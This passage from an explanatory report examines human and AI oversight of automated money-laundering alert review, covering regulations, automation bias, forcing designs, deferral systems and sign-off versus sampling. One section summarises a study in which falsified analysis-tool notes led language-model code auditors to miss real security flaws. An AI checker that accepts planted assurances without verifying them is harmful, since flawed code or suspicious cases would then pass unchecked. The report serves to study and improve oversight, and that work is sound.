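| UK law | No | In the regulator's guidance | In the regulator's guidance | No specific record of the review |
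| New York, Part 504 | No | Yes | Firm must identify who decides | Yes |
| US federal guidance on decisions not to report | No | No | No | Encouraged |

The time column is empty because none of the rules specifies how long a review must take. This is defensible, since some alerts need only a few seconds, but it allows a firm to comply with the wording of every rule in the table and still give its reviewers too little time to read the files.

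The AI Act's automatic logs have a limit too, since a recorded approval doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the evidence.

### Who bears the duty

Critics object that human reviewers can't do what these rules expect of them. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Johannes Walter of the ZEW economic research institute says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". He adds that people don't always judge an AI's decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how the AI reached them.

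The invented firm's reviewers also lack the time to clear their queue properly. Telling them about automation bias doesn't give them more time and, if Parasuraman and Manzey are right about training, won't cure the bias either. But if an alert they closed later turns out to have been a serious case, they are still on record as having closed it.

Laux and Ruschemeier's answer to this objection is to hold the organisations responsible. The AI Act already places its oversight duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual reviewer. However, it mentions automation bias only in the article addressed to providers. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer also affects automation bias when it decides how many alerts each reviewer handles, how much training they get and whom to hire.

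They therefore argue that Articles 14 and 26 belong together, and that a deployer should have to address automation bias as far as it controls the causes. They also reject the idea that a provider can meet its duty with a warning on the screen. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a measure that makes no difference to reviewers' behaviour shouldn't count. This is a plausible reading, but it isn't settled law. They would also like the technical standards for the Act to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes as the evidence does. (Ben Green, another critic, would go further and make institutions justify their use of an AI system in the first place, as *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* explains.)

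Moving the duty to the organisation makes sense because the organisation, unlike the reviewer, can change the workload. The duty still isn't easy to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind. Careful people also make mistakes, so one mistaken approval rarely shows that a reviewer was biased, and an investigator would need to examine many decisions. Recreating the working conditions in an experiment would probably cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and the time stamps.

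Time stamps would be powerful evidence against a reviewer who approves 3,000 recommendations a day, but they would prove little about a slower one.

The investigator also has to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider considers it fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75%, so it fails the provider's test, but a court applying discrimination law might reach a different conclusion. With a closed money-laundering alert, there may be no reliable answer about whether closing it was right.

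Seeded test alerts would solve this problem. But a firm that used them and found a catch rate of 20% would have produced strong evidence that its human oversight doesn't work, and a regulator or plaintiff might later obtain it. A firm that never measured its catch rate would have only time stamps to hand over. None of the rules described here expressly requires a firm to measure its catch rate.

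## Which safeguards improve review, and when to stop reviewing every alert

A firm that measures its reviewers' catch rate at 20% has to either try to improve the reviews or stop reviewing some alerts and spend the time on others. Most ways of improving reviews take time, which the hypothetical firm's 40 reviewers don't have.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, so a reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's recommendation should be harder to mislead. Deciding first is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI, which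 identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, offered a suggestion with an explanation. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
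| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people in the forcing groups found the ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They seem to have rejected more good advice along with the bad, which may still be worthwhile in a queue where a missed case does far more harm than a needless escalation.

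Answering first was not significantly better than waiting or clicking, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small difference. At 1,000 alerts a day, a 30-second wait takes about eight hours, while a two-minute first judgement takes 33 hours, or 13% of the invented firm's capacity. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex to use.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer helps less if the reviewer knows too little to judge it. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, all participants answered difficult questions on subjects such as contract law and medicine before consulting the AI. They got 55% right at first and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Most participants had little more than a guess to compare with the AI's answer.

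A firm could ask reviewers to record their own judgement on 50 random alerts a day before seeing the AI's assessment. This would take under two hours a day at two minutes per alert. The firm could then count how often reviewers abandon a correct decision after seeing the assessment.

### A reason for agreeing

When reviewers must write reasons only for escalations, the extra work discourages them from escalating. Requiring reasons for closures too would reduce that effect. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for 940 closures a day would take nearly eight hours.

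It is less clear that writing a reason makes reviewers think harder. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists written reasons among the cognitive forcing designs that earlier research found to reduce overreliance. It also seems to credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that people do better when they have to consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of their three designs required them to.

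A reviewer can satisfy a requirement to give a written reason by pasting "consistent with business type" 200 times. A better form might ask which document would look different if the recommendation were wrong. For the restaurant owner's alert, the answer is the till records, which aren't in the file, so a reviewer who fills in the form honestly will notice that they are missing.

### A second reviewer

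A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed if the firm hides the first reviewer's decision from them. If two reviewers each miss half of the real cases, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only a quarter. But their mistakes probably aren't independent, because the same misleading summary can fool both of them.

Two reviewers may also disagree so often that the firm needs a third. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a test in which security analysts sorted alerts about possible cyberattacks. Three analysts given the same unranked queue escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the alerts, and agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. If the first two saw the same alerts, they disagreed on at least 45% of them.

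The four analysts appear to have spent less than two seconds per decision, though, making 13,798 decisions in eight sessions of about 45 minutes. Reviewers with more time and fuller files would presumably agree more often.

At the invented firm, a blind second review of every closed high-severity alert would take at least 70 hours a day, over a quarter of the firm's capacity. The firm would do better to recheck the alerts that reviewers closed against the AI's advice. The AI recommends escalating 60 alerts a day, of which 40 are real. If reviewers dismiss 25 of the 60, at least five of those dismissed are real, and rechecking all 25 at an hour each would take 25 hours a day.

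### Workload caps and rotation

A cap of 19 alerts per reviewer per day would allow the full 20 minutes for each alert. The team would then clear 760 of the 1,000 daily alerts. To handle the other 240, managers would have to hire 13 more reviewers, raise the thresholds or close some alerts unread. A cap stops reviewers from hiding a staff shortage by hurrying, but it doesn't fix the shortage or ensure that reviewers use the extra time.

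Rotation is meant to relieve monotony. Going further, by mixing the severity tiers and hiding their labels, could make reviewers miss more real cases. A manager might do this so that nobody spends a whole day on low-severity alerts, since people who rarely see a real case become less willing to escalate. Under the cut-off formula from the section on alert fatigue, reviewers who know an alert's tier and try to make as few mistakes as possible would miss about 8 of the 30 real cases in the high tier, 10 of the 15 in the medium tier and nearly all 5 in the low tier, or 23 in total. If they treated all 1,000 alerts alike, they would miss 34. Mixing the tiers would make them slightly more suspicious of low alerts but much less suspicious of high ones, where most of the real cases are.

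This result comes from a calculation rather than a trial, and it assumes that real cases look equally suspicious in every tier. Still, it seems safer to move reviewers between tiers from day to day and leave the labels visible. The drawback is that moving reviewers makes less use of their experience, since someone who has reviewed restaurants for years knows what their takings look like.

### Feedback and pay

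The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. It lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy. Error rates for each type of alert would be more useful to reviewers than a low overall rate, which could encourage them to relax. For example (with invented figures), if reviewers knew that the AI was wrong about 1% of alerts on restaurants and 15% of alerts on new companies, rather than only that it was wrong about 3% overall, they would know where to look.

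Level 2 reviewers can provide feedback with the least extra work because they already investigate what level 1 escalates, but their feedback covers only those alerts. A level 1 reviewer who hears about every needless escalation but never about a wrong closure will learn to close more alerts. Feedback on closures has to come from seeded test alerts or a second review of closed alerts.

Pay could help too. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the automation bias in experiments arises because participants have no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. The evidence on bonuses is mixed. Higher pay helped participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze study, but Beck and colleagues' prize made no measurable difference, and neither did Recchia and colleagues' £6 bonus. No participant earned the £6, which required an AI that imitated their way of questioning to improve its own accuracy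 by at least ten percentage points.

The bonus in the maze study paid participants for each correct answer, and they could easily check their answers. A firm can pay reviewers this way only for alerts whose correct answers it already knows, and there are too few of those to judge one reviewer fairly. It can more easily stop paying reviewers by the number of alerts they close, and perhaps reward the whole team for the share of test alerts it catches. Reviewers would then probably work more slowly, so the firm would have to accept a larger backlog or hire more people.

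### Sending each alert to the right person

The coordinators at the European bank described earlier assigned alerts by type and urgency. Software could instead learn which reviewers tend to be right about each kind of alert and assign alerts accordingly. In research on "learning to defer", a system either decides a case itself or passes it to the person most likely to get it right.

A simple version sends every difficult case to the best reviewer, who soon runs out of time. Suppose that Ana and Ben each have time for one more alert, and that these are their chances of deciding correctly:

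| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about a restaurant | 95% | 90% |
| Alert about a new company | 90% | 60% |

A system that assigns alerts in order gives the restaurant alert to Ana and the new company alert to Ben, for an average accuracy of 77.5%. Swapping the two raises the average to 90%, but the system has to evaluate both alerts together to find that assignment.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that does this for a whole batch of fraud alerts. Most of them work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. One model estimates the chance that an application for a bank account is fraudulent. Another learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a given application. A solver then looks for the best assignment:

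$$\max_{A}\ \sum_i \sum_j P_{ij}A_{ij} \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i A_{ij} = H_j$$

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the chance that decision-maker *j* is right about alert *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* receives that alert and 0 if not. Every alert goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst *j* receives *H*ⱼ alerts, the number they have time for. During training, the system gives more weight to cases where a mistake would be expensive, to minimize total cost rather than the number of mistakes.

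The system needs only one analyst's decision on each past alert, which is practical because few firms have the whole team review every alert. Alves and colleagues also train the fraud model on all the alerts, including those it would normally send to analysts, so that it can take over when analysts are away.

The test used a public dataset of one million synthetic applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. The nine analysts were also simulated. For each alert, a program took the correct answer and reversed it with a probability that depended on the analyst, the application and the score from the separate model that had raised the alert. Each analyst handled about a tenth of the alerts, and the fraud model decided the remaining tenth.

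The table shows the average cost of mistakes per 100 alerts when a missed fraud costs 1 and a needless rejection costs 0.057, or about one eighteenth as much:

| Who decides | 5% of honest applications flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the bank rejects every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The model alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and model, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| A rival deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
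| Alves and colleagues' method | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Across six scenarios with different costs and alert rates, they report an average reduction of 8.4%, roughly their system's margin over the rival method. Their system clearly outperformed that method in five scenarios. In the sixth, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a needless rejection, it was no better than assigning alerts at random.

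The simulated analysts make errors according to a simple formula and never get tired, so the gain with real people could be quite different. A bigger obstacle for an anti-money-laundering team is that the experiment used the correct answer for every application, while the team has mostly its own past decisions. A system trained on those decisions would learn which reviewers agree with them, even where the decisions were wrong.

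The best reviewers also need protection from unfair evaluation. If the system sends them the hardest alerts, their measured accuracy will fall, and a manager who compares raw scores will penalise them for handling harder work. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases and judging their performance on those.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a related problem in which a language model answers some cases and passes others to busy experts. The system learns as it runs from expert answers that arrive late, and it gives more weight to experts' time when they have a backlog. It gets human answers only for the cases it passes on. An alert system that learned this way would get no correction on the alerts it closed itself unless someone reviewed a sample of them.

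### A second AI as checker

A second AI can read every file without the boredom that affects human reviewers. Suppose it reads the 940 alerts that the first AI recommends closing and flags seven of the ten wrong closures and 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers would then read about 54 alerts instead of 940, and about 13% of those 54 would be wrong closures. This works only if the second AI checks the evidence itself rather than relying on the first AI's explanation.

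Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models treat another program's claims. They gave the models code, some of it with security flaws, along with notes from an analysis tool, some of which they had falsified. A false assurance described a missing safety check as present, while a false alarm described an existing check as missing. The study covers 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

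False assurances lowered the share of real flaws that the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, could usually spot false assurances but often didn't check them unless asked. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

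Alert files contain many assurances, such as "Cash deposits are normal for this type of business." A second AI might well accept such a statement without checking it, just as a hurried person would.

Better instructions did not reliably solve the problem. The most promising wording raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the code that Liu and Gao used to choose it, but by only 8 points on new code, a gain that could be due to chance. Splitting the work into two steps helped more. The model first checked each claim against the code, then judged the code with the refuted claims marked. On new examples, this raised accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% for deepseek-chat and from 78% to 84% for qwen-plus, though the qwen-plus gain could also be due to chance. The method doubles the number of calls to the model.

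The same checking step was far too sceptical of real warnings. Deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true statements it checked about what the code failed to guarantee. A compliance checker like this might dismiss the restaurant's flat card takings as a false concern. A firm could limit the damage by letting the second AI reopen closed alerts but never close one itself. Code also usually contains the evidence needed to check a claim about it, while an alert file may lack evidence that more checking can't supply, such as till records nobody has requested.

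### Three positions on human sign-off

None of these remedies makes review reliable enough to settle whether a person should read every alert.

The best argument for having a person sign off on every alert is that even poor reviewers find some real cases, and closed alerts are rarely reviewed again. A person may also notice a kind of laundering that is new to the AI. The argument is strongest for alerts the AI recommends closing, because reviewing them can only add to the cases found.

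When the AI recommends escalating cases, a reviewer can mistakenly dismiss real ones along with the false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the effect for a security system that detects 98.4% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 14.3% of harmless events. If an analyst who recognises 90% of real attacks checks every alert, the false alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, to 88.5%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm.

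Supporters of automatic closure would let software close the low-tier alerts and have people audit a random sample. They can argue that when reviewers sign off an alert in one minute, the firm records a review but gets little actual scrutiny, and then relies on a check that may miss four cases in five. Closing those alerts openly at least forces somebody to accept responsibility for the number missed, and it frees careful reviewers for the alerts most likely to matter. The weakness is that the firm knowingly leaves real cases unread, and a new form of laundering may land in the low tier because the AI doesn't recognise it.

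Ben Green, the critic mentioned in the previous section, argued in 2022 that an organisation should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. The organisation gets the savings from AI, sets the workload and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, so it should carry the burden of proof. People rarely ask for evidence that human review works because it sounds reassuring, but the catch rates in experiments suggest they should.

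The old process usually hasn't passed such a test either. A firm that waits for proof will go on using fixed rules and hurried reviewers whose catch rate nobody knows. Green's demand is fairer if it applies to both the old and new processes. This wouldn't settle whether to use sign-off or sampling, but a firm would need numbers for whichever it uses.

### Ten hours on the low tier

The invented firm's low tier has 600 alerts a day, of which 5 are real. Suppose reviewers can spend only ten hours a day on them. If they spend one minute on each alert and catch 20% of the real cases, they find one a day on average. If they instead spend six minutes on each of 100 random alerts and catch 80% of the real cases, they find an average of 0.67 a day, because the sample contains only 0.83 on average.

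Sign-off therefore finds about one more case every three days. Because it covers six times as many alerts, it finds more cases as long as its catch rate is above a sixth of the careful reviewers' rate, or about 13% here.

| What changes | Found per day by one-minute sign-off | Found per day by six-minute sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (20% and 80%) | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Sign-off catches only 10% | 0.5 | 0.67 |
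| Sign-off catches 40% | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Careful review catches only 50% | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| The tier holds 30 real cases, not 5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The sample also indicates how many real cases are in the low tier. After 20 working days, its reviewers will have read 2,000 alerts and found about 13 real cases. Adjusting for the 20% of real cases they miss gives an estimate of about 100 among the month's 12,000 low-tier alerts, with a plausible range of roughly 50 to 170. Sign-off would find 20 cases in the same month, but reviewers couldn't tell from that count alone whether the tier held 20 or 100.

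This advantage is smaller if the firm already uses seeded test alerts to measure its catch rate. If it knows sign-off catches about 20% of cases, it can estimate from 20 cases found that the tier contains about 100. That estimate depends on how closely the test alerts resemble real cases. The sample has a similar weakness, because somebody has to establish the 80%.

The harm from a missed case affects how much the estimate costs, but not which plan finds more cases. If catching a case saves $2,000, the cases missed because of sampling are worth about $670 a day. If it saves $1 million, they are worth over $330,000 a day, which no sensible firm would pay for an estimate. A firm with that much at stake also shouldn't limit review to ten hours. Spending six minutes on each of the 600 alerts takes 60 hours and finds four real cases. At the $20 per review assumed earlier, that costs $12,000 a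 day, so it is worthwhile if each case caught saves more than $3,000.

A third plan may make better use of the firm's ten hours. If the AI's risk score puts half of the low tier's real cases among the 80 riskiest alerts, reviewers who spend six minutes on each of those will find two real cases a day. They can spend the remaining two hours on 20 alerts chosen at random from the other 520. This sample will give only a rough estimate of how many real cases automatic closure misses, because it will include only about two a month.

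The firm's earlier plan gave the low tier 60 hours. Cutting that to ten lowers the team's utilisation from 100% to 81%, which would stop the backlog from growing, but reviewers would then find at most one case a day in the low tier instead of four. The cut is worthwhile if the 50 hours saved prevent more harm elsewhere. If reviewers currently catch 80% of the 45 real cases in the other two tiers, they miss nine a day. They would have to use the extra hours to catch more than three of those, assuming that the cases are equally serious.

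### Automatic closure in practice

The European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied tried closing its lowest-scoring alerts automatically and had a team check the closures afterwards. Workload fell by 20%, but that figure doesn't measure how many real cases the software closed. WorkFusion's count of large US banks that have adopted AI-based decisions doesn't show how many alerts are closed without a person reading them.

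Wolters Kluwer's survey of 230 US banking professionals is also weak evidence of how many institutions are deploying AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, or planning to. The company asked where such agents create the greatest risk because of insufficient human control, and only 12.61% answered that they had no deployment yet. It concludes that the vast majority of institutions are deploying agents or planning to, but a respondent whose bank has no agents could still have named the place where they would be most dangerous.

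US supervisors encouraged banks to experiment in their 2018 joint statement, but their action against U.S. Bank shows that there are limits. The bank's caps worked much like automatic closure, since they kept suspicious activity away from reviewers. But the bank also concealed the caps from its supervisor, so the case gives little idea of how supervisors would treat a bank that closed alerts openly and acted on what it found in its samples.

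A firm that reviews only a sample of a tier should decide beforehand what result would make it start reviewing the whole tier again. The invented firm, which samples 100 alerts a day, could do so whenever it finds 20 or more real cases in a month's sample. With five real cases a day in the tier, it would reach that threshold by chance in about one month in 20. If the number doubled to ten a day, the firm would find about 27 in an average month, and it would notice the increase within a month about nine times in ten.
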